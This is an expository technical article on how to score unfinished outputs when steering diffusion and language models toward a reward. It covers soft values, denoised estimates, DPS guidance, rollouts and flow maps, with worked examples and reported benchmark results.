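# Judging unfinished outputs by their predicted final form when steering generative models

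## Why unfinished outputs have to be scored

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new things of the same kind, such as pictures, text or protein sequences. Most current models build an output over many small steps, with some randomness at each. Steering a model means shifting its outputs toward a goal that its training did not fully capture, such as producing images that match a caption more closely, proteins that bind more tightly or answers that pass a safety check. The goal usually takes the form of a *reward*, a number that a scoring procedure assigns to a finished output.

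Steering happens while the model is still generating the output, but the reward can be computed only once the output is finished. Steering methods therefore predict the final form of an unfinished output, score that prediction, and use the score to steer.

### How a model builds an output

A diffusion model, a common design for image generation, learns to remove noise. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the standard method. Training mixes a real picture x_0 with random noise ε to get x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, where the schedule (α_t, σ_t) sets the amount of each. The picture is clean at t = 0 and almost entirely noise at t = T. A neural network learns to predict the noise in x_t. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise x_T, removes a little of the predicted noise, usually adds a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches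 a finished picture x_0. The same prediction also gives a one-step guess at the finished picture, called the denoised estimate, which is the average of all the pictures that x_t could still become.

Because of the fresh randomness, one noisy image can end in many different pictures. (Deterministic samplers exist too. With those, all the chance lies in the initial noise.)

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. A half-written answer is legible, unlike an image at high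 noise, but it too has a great many possible endings.

### No reward until the last step

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats generation as a chain of decisions, one per denoising step, where the reward is zero at every step except the last.

The scoring procedure can be run on an unfinished output, but the result may not be useful. A program that rates the beauty of photographs will score an image that is nine-tenths static, but the score will reflect the static. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem has nothing to check at token 40. Some partial text looks easier to judge, since an insult in the first line will still be there at the end. Even so, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls the target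 of steering "non-causal", meaning that how often a given third token should appear depends on text that does not exist yet.

### What steering aims at

Maximising the reward alone would push the model toward whatever single output scores highest, however strange. The usual objective therefore charges for departing from the original model. Write p for the model's own distribution over finished outputs and q for the steered one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Steering then looks for the q that maximises

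E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p),

where E_q is the average over outputs from q, and λ, the reward strength, sets how cheap departures are. The solution is the *reward-tilted distribution*:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(λr(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(λr(x)) under p.

The proof takes one line. Writing out KL(q‖p*) and rearranging gives

E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p*).

Only the last term depends on q, so the objective is highest when that term is zero, which happens when q equals p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this identity to argue that, for language models, maximising reward with a KL penalty amounts to approximating p*.

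An extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e^λ, which is about 7.4 at λ = 2. As λ approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the original model's distribution, p. As λ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the model can produce, but an output with zero probability under p stays at zero. Many papers use a temperature, 1/λ, instead, often written α. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that conditioning is a special case. If the reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to a label and λ = 1, the tilted distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives for outputs with that label.

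### Best-of-N, which needs no forecast

The simplest steering method draws N complete outputs independently, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it never has to score an unfinished output.

Best-of-N is a respectable baseline. It stays close to the original model, with a divergence of at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) also proves that the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution goes to zero as the text gets longer, in a simplified setting where each token depends only on a limited stretch of text before it and the reward adds up along the sequence. But N has to grow exponentially with length for this to hold.

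The main objection is the exponential number of samples this requires. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the problem in a toy model where tokens are independent and each has its own reward. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each "good" with probability one half, and the reward is the share of good ones. The paper's bound implies that a complete text reaches 75% good tokens with a probability of at most about one in 270,000, so best-of-N would need a very large N. Drawing two candidates at each position and keeping the better one gives 75% on average, using 200 token draws.

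In real text, however, tokens are not independent and the reward is rarely a sum of per-token rewards, as the paper itself notes. The low-compute method also needs a reward for each token, which a reward on finished outputs doesn't provide, so it needs a substitute.

### Expected reward and soft value

Let s be an unfinished output, either a noisy image x_t or the first i tokens of a text, and let s′ be the same output one generation step later. A completion of s is any finished output that the model could produce from it. The obvious score for s is its *expected reward*, the average of the reward r over all completions, weighted by the unsteered model's probability of producing each one from s.

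Exact sampling from p* needs a different average, the *soft value*:

V(s) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λr(x)) | s].

The soft value takes the exponential of each completion's reward, averages the results, and then undoes the exponential, so high-reward completions count for more. By Jensen's inequality, the soft value is never below the expected reward. The two are equal when every completion has the same reward, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as λ goes to zero.

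Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, start from an equivalent definition of the soft value that explains why it differs from expected reward. They work with costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards, the soft value at s is the most that steering the remaining steps can achieve, measured as the average reward minus the KL penalty for steering. Expected reward is the average reward when the generator runs the remaining steps without steering.

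Soft values at neighbouring steps obey the *soft Bellman recursion*:

exp(λV(s)) = E[exp(λV(s′)) | s], with V(x) = r(x) for a finished output x.

The expectation runs over the model's ordinary next step. In principle one could begin with the rewards of all finished outputs and work backwards to the start. The recursion also gives the rule for exact steering:

p*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · exp(λV(s′)) / exp(λV(s)).

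The rule multiplies the model's probability for each possible next step by the exponential of λ times the soft value of where that step leads. The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. When the rule is multiplied over all the steps of a run, every intermediate value cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the original probability of the run times exp(λr(x)), divided by Z. The steered process therefore produces exactly the tilted distribution, provided the steering also covers the first draw, which for diffusion is the initial noise.

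In statistics, exp(λV) is also called the ideal twisting function, the factor that certain sampling algorithms use to weight partial results. Zhao and colleagues derive it for text as a sum over all possible continuations.

That sum is impractical to compute exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 100 positions left allows about 10^470 continuations. Uehara and colleagues describe a second obstacle for diffusion. Even with a perfect value function, there are so many possible next states that normalising the steered step is hard. Practical methods approximate both the sum and the normalisation.

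### Two states and two rankings

An example shows how much the choice of average matters. From state A, the model is equally likely to end with a reward of 0 or 2. From state B, it always ends with a reward of 1.2.

B has the higher expected reward, 1.2 against 1.0. But A has the higher soft value when λ = 2. The exponentials of λr for A's two endings are 1 and 54.6, which average 27.8, and half the logarithm of that gives A a soft value of about 1.66. B has only one ending, so its soft value stays at 1.2. Ideal steering from A would raise the probability of the good ending from 50% to about 98%, and the average reward to 1.96, with a penalty of 0.30.

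Suppose the model, unsteered, moves to A or B with equal probability. Exact steering then behaves as follows:

| λ | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Probability of moving to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.2 | 72% |
| 5 | 1.86 | 1.2 | 96% |

The ranking flips at λ ≈ 0.41. At λ = 2, using expected reward in the steering rule would send only 40% of runs to A instead of 72%, even if the expected-reward estimate were perfect.

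The soft value is not always the better score. Liang and Yu consider users who especially want to avoid bad outcomes, as in molecule design, where a good average can hide some highly unstable candidates. Their goal includes the average loss over the worst fraction of outputs, known as conditional value-at-risk. For any fixed threshold separating acceptable from bad, the recursion keeps its form, and only the score of finished outputs changes, with extra weight on shortfalls. Their method searches for the threshold, but fixing it here keeps the arithmetic short. If the threshold is a reward of 1.2 and each shortfall counts double, B still scores 1.2, while A's endings now score −1.2 and 1.2. A's soft value at λ = 2 drops to about 0.86, which puts B ahead again.

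Dai and Du also caution that, when planning in an uncertain world, the tilted distribution reweights every source of chance toward favourable outcomes, including chance that no planner controls. When a model writes text or denoises an image, the randomness comes from its own sampling, which a steering method can change. If A's coin flip happened in the outside world, or if no one planned to steer after A, A would be worth only its average of 1.0.

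Scoring an unfinished output means judging the range of final outputs it could become. Which of two unfinished outputs deserves the higher score depends on the goal and on what will happen to them next.

### Three uses for the score

*Guidance* changes the generation step itself. In diffusion, each step draws the next image from a bell curve around a predicted mean, and guidance moves that mean in the direction that raises the score. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) gives the shift as λσ_t² times the gradient of the soft value, where σ_t² is the variance of the step. Guidance needs a score with a usable gradient, which is often available from a learned image rater but often not from a physics simulation of a molecule.

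*Selection* works without gradients. It runs several unfinished outputs, called particles, side by side and uses their scores to choose which to copy and which to drop. A variant draws several candidate next steps for each output and keeps one. Unlike best-of-N, selection can drop a poor attempt early and use the computation elsewhere, but it can also drop one that would have ended well.

In *training*, the score changes the model's weights so that its ordinary steps come to resemble the steered ones. This requires extra computation once, during training, rather than for every output. In their tutorial on fine-tuning, Uehara and colleagues say the main advantage comes when good outputs are rare. Rejecting bad samples works only if the original model produces good ones fairly often, while a retrained model can learn to make outputs that the original almost never would.

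## Scoring the average of all possible endings

Since the soft value is impractical to compute exactly, many steering methods for diffusion models approximate it by scoring the denoised estimate, which is the average of all possible completions. This takes one pass through the network and one call to the reward procedure. However, the reward of the average completion generally differs from the average reward across completions, and both generally differ from the soft value.

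### Where the average comes from

Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced the same noisy image x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε. Averaging both sides over those combinations, weighted by their probability given x_t, yields x_t = α_t x̂_0 + σ_t ε̂, where x̂_0 is the average picture and ε̂ the average noise. Training minimises the squared error of the noise prediction, and the guess with the smallest squared error is the average, so the network's output approximates ε̂. Rearranging gives

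x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t.

*Tweedie's formula* reaches the same average from the probability density p_t of noisy images. That density is a mixture of bell curves, one centred on α_t x_0 for each possible picture x_0, all with variance σ_t². The logarithm of each bell curve has the gradient (α_t x_0 − x_t)/σ_t². Differentiating log p_t averages these gradients, with weights that Bayes' rule supplies:

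∇ log p_t(x_t) = (α_t x̂_0 − x_t) / σ_t², and therefore x̂_0 = (x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / α_t.

This is exactly the average if the network is perfect. Otherwise, the first formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by σ_t/α_t, which is about 10 when α_t = 0.1 and falls to zero as the picture becomes clean.

### Two substitutions

Using r(x̂_0) in place of the soft value takes two steps, which Jain and colleagues set out as follows:

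V(x_t) ≈ E[r(x_0) | x_t] ≈ r(x̂_0).

The first step replaces the soft value with the expected reward, which by Jensen's inequality is never higher. For small λ, the expected reward is lower by about (λ/2) times the variance of the reward across completions.

The second step moves the average inside the reward, and the direction of the error depends on the reward's shape. If r is convex (curving upwards, like x²), the averaged ending scores no higher than the endings' mean score, so both steps err downwards and r(x̂_0) is too low. If r is concave, the averaged ending scores at least as high as that mean, so the two errors have opposite signs and either can be larger. A learned image rater is neither convex nor concave overall, so the sign of its error can change from one image to the next.

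In *PIRF*, a paper on generating physically valid data, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) count the network's error as a further approximation, since in practice the reward procedure scores the network's estimate of the average rather than the exact average.

### An output with two endings

Suppose an output is a single number that can end only as +1 or −1. If +1 has a probability of 70%, the average ending is m = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Three rewards give these scores at λ = 2:

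| Reward | Soft value | Expected reward | Reward of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = x² | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| r = −x² | −1 | −1 | −0.16 |
| r = x | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With r = x², the endings +1 and −1 both score 1, so the reward favours neither. But their average, m, scores m², which rises as m moves away from zero. A method that follows this score therefore pushes the sample towards whichever ending is already more likely. For example, if 70% of the model's outputs are +1, m is near 0.4 for almost every sample at high noise, because x_t carries little information there. The method then pushes almost every sample towards +1, and the share of +1 endings rises above 70%, although the reward-tilted distribution keeps it at 70%.

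With r = −x², the push reverses. The average scores best at m = 0, where both endings are equally likely, so the method pulls the sample towards the middle. At λ = 2, this pull is stronger than the model's own pull towards the more likely ending whenever that ending has a probability below about 93%. A sample that stays in the middle until the last step can come out near 0, a value that the original model never produces.

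For images, the equivalent of 0 is a blur. If a half-made portrait could still face left or right, the average blends both versions, and a reward for sharpness or symmetry will score that blend. The blend may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case its score means little. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) similarly state in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* that rewards are typically well defined only for fully denoised images.

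### Guidance through the average

The best-known method of this kind is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022 for reconstructing images from noisy measurements. At each step, the network computes x̂_0, a decoder turns it into pixels if the model works in a compressed space, and the reward model scores the result. DPS then backpropagates through all of these components to find how a small change in x_t would change the score, and shifts the next step in the direction that raises the score.

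Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, derives a formula for the error in this direction. It starts from how the probabilities of the endings change with x_t:

∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = (α_t/σ_t²)(x_0 − x̂_0).

A small move in x_t therefore makes endings on that side of the average more likely. Weighting this by the reward and averaging gives the exact gradient of the expected reward:

∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = (α_t/σ_t²) · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t].

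The covariance runs over the possible endings and points in the direction in which better endings differ from worse ones. The DPS gradient turns out to have the same form, but with r replaced by r̄, the straight-line approximation to r at the point x̂_0. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

DPS gradient − exact gradient = −(α_t/σ_t²) · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − r̄(x_0) | x_t].

So DPS misses the part of the reward that is nonlinear across the endings. If the endings lie close together, a smooth reward is nearly linear between them and the error is small. If they fall into separate groups, the error can be large. In the two-ending example with r = x², the exact covariance is zero because the reward is the same at both endings. But the tangent to r at m has slope 2m, so DPS returns 2m(1 − m²)α_t/σ_t² instead of zero.

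To save compute, some methods replace the generator's derivative with a constant instead of differentiating through the generator. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common in flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Using a constant drops the covariance of the endings, which would otherwise confine the push to directions in which real endings differ.

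Kim's formula measures the error against the expected reward, so it covers only the second substitution. The third row of the table shows the effect of the first substitution alone. With r = x, the reward is linear and DPS gives the exact gradient of the expected reward, but it still steers wrongly for λ = 2. When +1 has a probability of 50%, the DPS push is about twice as strong as the correct push, which is the gradient of the soft value. At 95%, it is nearly four times as strong. At 5%, where a good ending is still possible but unlikely, it is little more than a quarter as strong.

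Guidance on its own has no step that corrects such errors. It moves a single sample, and each new gradient starts from wherever the earlier pushes have left it. A wrong push early on may settle which ending the sample reaches, and later gradients, however accurate, then only improve the details of that ending. (Methods that run several samples can compensate by reweighting them.)

### Does guidance really tilt?

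*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) examines whether guidance reaches the reward-tilted distribution in cases simple enough to solve exactly. At each step, its guidance samples a small number k of endings and averages exp(λr) over them, instead of using the denoised average. The results still apply here because, with k = 1 and many small steps, the sampling noise averages out and leaves the gradient of the expected reward. For the paper's main example, a bell-curve distribution with the reward r(x) = −‖x − a‖², this is also the gradient of r(x̂_0), because the spread of the endings doesn't depend on x_t.

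Let s² be the variance of the model's outputs in some direction, and let u = λs². Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2u/(1 + 2u) of the way to the target a and shrinks the variance to s²/(1 + 2u). One-ending guidance shrinks the variance to s²·exp(−2u). At u = 1, exact tilting moves the mean 67% of the way to the target and keeps a third of the variance. One-ending guidance moves the mean about 108% of the way, past the point where the reward is highest, and keeps 14% of the variance.

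So the outputs crowd together near the reward's peak and lose the variety of the original model. The reward here is a simple quadratic, and the over-optimisation comes entirely from the approximation. Practitioners usually call such over-optimisation reward hacking and blame it on flaws in learned reward models. Sampling more endings helps very slowly. The paper proves that the result with k endings differs from the one-ending result by at most a constant times the square root of log k.

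Dandapanthula and Boffi correct for this case with little extra computation by replacing λ with λ/(1 + 2λs_t²), where s_t² is the variance of the endings that remain possible from x_t. This weakens guidance early on, when the possible endings vary widely, and restores it to full strength at the end. The correction is exact when the outputs follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction. For real image models, users have to tune the assumed variance by hand.

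The repair does not help a sample that is heading for the wrong kind of ending. The paper's second example has two well-separated, equally likely groups of outputs, one of which has a penalty R. Exact tilting picks the better group with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows. Guidance with any finite number of endings picks it only half the time, because the reward is flat within each group and has no gradient. Scoring the denoised average fails for the same reason. Best-of-N over independent guided runs succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−N), and a simulation closely matched this, succeeding 93% of the time for N = 4 and 99.6% for N = 8.

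That example is extreme, since most learned rewards are not flat. But the failure also appeared in tests of FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. A reward for blueness produced flat blue pictures without the artist and candles in the prompt. A reward for brightness in one corner removed the welder who was standing in the way. Weakening guidance early kept the subjects in both cases. These illustrations use four images per condition, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

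In a third test, the prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign reading ECLIPSE, and the reward was a vision-language model's judgment of whether the sign was clearly readable. Over 20 images per condition, the average probability of "yes" was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with guidance and 0.83 with weakened early guidance. Guidance seems to have lowered the score it was meant to raise, although the error ranges of the first two figures overlap slightly. Keeping the best of 16 raised all three averages to between 0.90 and 0.91. The guidance in these image tests used sampled endings and ran for only five steps, so the figures do not measure DPS itself.

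### Stronger rewards, larger errors

Kim and colleagues report that the error of the one-step estimate increases in proportion to λ. Part of this increase comes from the units in which they measure the error. Their target, log E[exp(λr(x_0)) | x_t], is λ times the soft value V, and their approximation is λr(x̂_0). The error is therefore λ(V − r(x̂_0)), which would grow in proportion to λ even if the gap in reward units, V − r(x̂_0), stayed the same. This happens in the two-ending example with r = x², where V is 1 at every λ and the gap never changes.

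The gap also grows with λ in other cases. With r = x and equally likely endings, the average scores 0, while the soft value is 0.10 at λ = 0.2, 0.66 at λ = 2 and 0.86 at λ = 5. The soft value can't exceed 1, the reward of the best ending, so the error levels off in reward units.

Steering methods that copy and drop samples, though, weight each one by the exponential of λ times its score. At λ = 5, the correct weight in this example is about 74, but the estimate gives 1. An error shared by all the samples would cancel when they are compared. But samples differ in how open their endings are, so some of the error remains, and a large λ magnifies it.

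### Errors at different noise levels

The theory predicts the largest errors early in generation, when the possible endings vary most. Four tests are relevant to this prediction, but they measure different things.

Jain and colleagues trained a diffusion model on points from a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves and compared its one-step predictions with real data points. The predictions were fairly accurate close to t = 0 and became essentially random near pure noise. Jain and colleagues conclude that the value estimates used for guidance are also essentially random near pure noise. The test doesn't quite establish this, because it measures distance from data points rather than error in a reward. Even a perfect average would lie far from most data points at high noise, because the possible endings are so spread out. But a perfect average would also be nearly the same for every noisy start,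 so the random scatter in the predictions suggests that the network's errors, magnified by σ_t/α_t, add to the distance.

Kim tested the gradient on a mixture of three bell curves, for which the exact gradient of the expected reward is known. The DPS direction drifted further from the exact one as noise increased. Its samples also bunched towards the centre of the rewarded group, much as Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas predict. Every run started from the correct tilted distribution at a high noise level, so a bad start can't explain the result. A badly chosen guidance strength can't explain it either, because Kim tried a wide range of strengths and going above that range did not bring the samples closer to the target.

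No one knows the exact gradient for a large image model, so Kim measured how much a single guided step raises the final reward in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Using 14 prompts, Kim took 16 unfinished images in each of four noise bands and moved each image slightly forwards and backwards along the DPS direction. Kim then finished both versions eight times with shared random noise and compared their scores on HPSv2, a learned predictor of human preferences. A step at high noise raised the score less than half as much as a step at low noise. Some of that drop may occur because any small change has little effect at high noise, rather than because the DPS direction is wrong, and the two causes are hard to separate without the exact gradient.

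The fourth test suggests that waiting until late in the run does not always help. Yuan and colleagues generated data for Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through porous material, with a reward that penalises violations of the governing equation. For 800 samples and 20 denoising steps, they compared the reward of the one-step estimate with the reward of the final output. The error remained high even in the last steps.

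This is probably because the reward depends on differences between neighbouring grid points, so slight blurring can change it a lot, and the average of two valid solutions to such a problem is generally not a valid solution. The finer the details a reward checks, the later in generation its scores become reliable. A reward for an image's overall impression can therefore be used earlier than one that checks whether an equation balances exactly.

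### When the average is good enough

Guidance can still raise rewards despite these problems. In Kim's main comparison, on 200 prompts with three random seeds, DPS raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.286 to 0.361. Kim's own method, which scores a partly denoised state instead of the average, raised it to 0.382, so the crude estimate used by DPS achieved most of that gain on this measure.

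Steering toward HPSv2 also improved the other quality measures for this model. Steering toward CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its caption, raised the CLIP score from 28.8 to 34.3 but lowered a separate measure of beauty from 5.35 to 4.96 and a second predictor of human preferences from 0.99 to 0.62. Errors in the estimate may not be the only cause of these drops, since pushing hard on any narrow reward can lower other scores.

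In physics, too, a flawed estimate can be useful. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, DiffusionPDE, a method that applies DPS, used guidance only in the last fifth of the steps. For Darcy flow, it cut the average violation of the equation from 18.3 to 8.0 with 80 steps, but only from 25.4 to 22.7 with 40 steps.

Yu and colleagues describe this kind of guidance as simple, flexible and needing little computation, but prone to push samples away from what the model would naturally produce. They derive an upper bound on the total error. The part that comes from scoring the average shrinks when the reward is smooth, when the predicted ending already scores well, and when the remaining endings lie close together. Another part grows with the number of rewards and with how much their gradients disagree. Steering towards a single smooth goal should therefore cause fewer problems than combining a caption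 match, a style and a safety constraint.

Computing r(x̂_0) takes one pass through the network, the decoder and the reward model, while finishing the image several times would take dozens or hundreds. But differentiating the score takes much more computation than evaluating it. In Kim's timings, DPS was the slowest of the image methods tested, taking 54.5 seconds for one large image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 17.8 seconds for guidance with a trained value model.

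Selection needs no gradient, so it gets the full saving. It can also work with a less accurate estimate, because it compares samples and can tolerate errors that leave their order unchanged. With r = x in the two-ending example, a higher average always means a higher soft value, so r(x̂_0) ranks every pair of samples correctly even though its values are wrong. With r = x², r(x̂_0) ranks a sample at m = 0.9 above one at m = 0.2, although both are certain to score 1. Kim and colleagues note that the particle methods they compare against rely on this estimate, which they call relatively practical.

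Using the estimate only near the end avoids most of the error when the reward is smooth, but by then the composition of the picture is fixed, and steering can change little beyond the details.

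## Better forecasts of the ending and what they cost

Steering early, before a picture's composition is settled, requires a better forecast than the denoised estimate. The better forecasts all take extra computation, either each time an unfinished output is judged or beforehand.

### Finishing the output several times

The most direct forecast is a *rollout*: the ordinary generator finishes the output, and the reward procedure scores the result. K rollouts from an unfinished output s give rewards r_1 to r_K and the estimate

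V̂(s) = (1/λ) log[(exp(λr_1) + … + exp(λr_K)) / K].

This needs no training and no gradient, and the reward procedure is applied only to finished outputs. The average inside the brackets is an unbiased estimate of E[exp(λr) | s]. But the logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it, and V̂ is therefore too low on average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) gives the general rule that any strictly convex or concave function of an unbiased but noisy estimate is biased.

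State A from the earlier example, which ends with a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, shows the size of the bias. Its soft value at λ = 2 is 1.66. With one rollout, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the estimate is the reward itself, which averages 1.0. With two rollouts, the estimate is 0 a quarter of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and 1.66 the remaining half, when the rollouts end differently. The average is 1.33. It rises to 1.55 with four rollouts and 1.62 with eight, and for large K the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

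State B always scores 1.2, so two rollouts are enough to put A ahead on average. But in any single comparison, there is a one-in-four chance that both rollouts from A score 0 and B wins.

Methods that weight samples by exp(λV) can use the unbiased average directly, without taking its logarithm. Guidance needs the gradient of the logarithm, which is a ratio of two averages. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Guide Your Flow* that finite-sample estimates of this gradient are biased but consistent, meaning they approach the right answer as the sample grows, and that rare high-reward endings can make them vary a lot. Suppose 1% of A's endings had a reward of 2 and the rest had a reward of 0. The soft value would be 0.21, but an estimate from ten rollouts would be 0 about 90% of the time and at least 0.92 otherwise.

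Rollouts also take a lot of computation. If a generator takes 50 steps and a steering method makes eight rollouts after each one, the rollouts alone take 9,800 network passes, compared with 50 for an unsteered image. Using a single rollout saves most of that computation but gives a poor estimate. In two-dimensional test problems, Jain and colleagues used 1,000 rollouts per state as the ground truth for the soft value. Compared with that ground truth, a single complete rollout and the denoised estimate both had high bias and high variance, and both generally did worse at higher noise.

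Discrete diffusion models, which generate sequences such as DNA, output probabilities for the clean symbols at every step. The method in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) uses one network pass to get these probabilities, then draws several complete sequences from them instead of running the remaining steps. But such models usually predict each position separately, so a sampled sequence may combine symbols that would not occur together in a real completion.

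### One sharp ending

Diffusion and flow models can also generate deterministically, following a smooth path from each noisy image to a finished one. A *flow map* is a network trained to jump from any noise level on this path to any lower one in a single pass. Given x_t, it returns a sharp image for the reward model to score, whereas the denoised estimate would be blurry.

Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, distilled such a map from FLUX.1-dev by training a fast network to imitate the slow one. This took about four hours on eight A100 processors. Their method, Flow Map Trajectory Tilting, guides each step with the gradient of the reward at the predicted ending. The reward's weight rises from zero at pure noise to full strength at the end.

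They tested it on UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts for which a vision-language model judges whether each image meets various criteria:

| Method | Criteria met | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unsteered | 61.8% | 180 |
| FLUX.1-dev, best-of-N | 73.8% | 11,520 |
| Tilting with the denoised estimate | 72.9% | 11,520 |
| Tilting with a one-step flow map | 74.9% | 3,840 |
| Tilting with a two-step flow map | 75.6% | 6,720 |

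The gains over best-of-N are small, but the one-step flow map needed only a third of the computation. The denoised estimate did slightly worse than best-of-N with the same computation.

The flow map scored 0.79 on GenEval, which automatically checks whether the objects, counts, colours and positions in an image match the prompt. Looking ahead with four ordinary diffusion steps used the same number of evaluations and scored 0.75, so the flow map's training seems to matter as well as the number of steps.

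On UniGenBench++, however, plain best-of-N with FLUX.1 Schnell, a distilled model that gives up some variety for quality, scored highest, ahead of methods with better forecasts. Sabour and colleagues argue that best-of-N fails when the reward depends on something the model almost never produces, such as a clock showing exactly 4:45, and their example images support this. They also found that the search could exploit loopholes in a vision-language reward unless the yes/no question was detailed enough.

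A flow map predicts a single sharp ending, even when several are possible. In the earlier example, an output ends at +1 or −1. If the model produces both equally often overall, the deterministic path from an unfinished output leads to whichever ending is more likely. With r = x², the flow map gives a score of 1, which is correct. With r = x, it gives 1 when +1 has a probability of 70% and −1 when +1 has a probability of 30%. The true soft values at λ = 2 are 0.83 and 0.42, so the flow map turns a difference of 0.41 into a difference of 2, the largest possible.

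Huang and colleagues show what the reward at the flow-map ending measures when steering one deterministic path. Their objective is the final reward minus a penalty for each push, equal to the push's squared size divided by 2λ. As λ goes to zero, the highest achievable value of this objective from x_t approaches the reward at the unsteered ending, and the gradient of that reward gives the best push, with an error of order λ². Guidance through the denoised estimate is the crudest version of this scheme because it replaces the curved path with one straight step.

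At higher reward strengths, such guidance narrows the outputs severely. For bell-curve outputs with a variance of 1 and the reward −‖x − a‖², exact tilting at λ = 1 keeps a third of the variance, while Huang and colleagues' formula for flow-map guidance gives about 0.2%. To counter this, they stop guiding early and let the model finish on its own. In one of their examples, guiding only the first 30% of the run brought the variance back to about the level of exact tilting. The usual advice for the denoised estimate is the opposite, because that estimate is safest to use near the end. On large image models, their method matched or beat existing ones with as few as three network evaluations, so ignoring the spread may be reasonable for someone who wants one good picture and doesn't need the tilted distribution.

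### Many endings in one step each

A *stochastic flow map* restores the spread of possible endings. It takes fresh noise along with x_t and returns one random completion, so different noise gives a different ending. *Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) developed the idea at about the same time.

Holderrieth and colleagues draw a completion of x_t by running a separate generation process that starts from fresh noise and keeps x_t fixed. At each step, they take a weighted average of x_t and the new, partly denoised image. This gives a single noisy image that the original network can denoise without retraining. They then train a second network to complete the whole process in one pass.

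The resulting endings go into the same formula as rollouts, so the estimate has the same downward bias from the logarithm, plus any error in the distilled network. Each ending takes only one pass, which reduces the total from 9,800 passes to 392 in the example with 50 steps and eight endings.

A related design takes the random noise of a particular run as input and reproduces where that run would go. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this a strong stochastic flow map. It can generate equilibrium shapes of molecules in one or two steps.

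Holderrieth and colleagues trained their one-pass sampler on fairly small image models. For large ones, they offer a variant that uses an existing deterministic flow map. It adds noise to x_t, jumps to a finished picture, and repeats with different noise. The resulting pictures do not have the right probabilities. The theory therefore includes weights that favour pictures from which x_t could plausibly have come, which makes the estimate consistent.

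In the large-scale tests, however, the correction terms grew with the size of the image and swamped the reward. Holderrieth and colleagues therefore based the weights on the reward alone and rescaled the parts of the gradient by hand. The consistency proof doesn't cover this simplified version.

It still performed well. On a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, GenEval scores and running times were:

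| Method | GenEval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.57 | 11 s |
| Guidance with one ending | 0.74 | 46 s |
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 703 s |
| Diamond Maps with 64 endings | 0.79 | 483 s |

Going from one ending to 64 added about 0.05 and took ten times as long. Some of that gain may come from having more pictures to choose from rather than from better guidance. Every method returned the highest-scoring picture it had produced, and with 64 endings at each of ten guided steps, Diamond Maps had 640 candidates. Dandapanthula and Boffi found that extra endings correct guidance only very slowly, at least for outputs that follow a bell curve, which is another reason for caution in crediting the gain to better guidance.

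### Training a model to read noisy images

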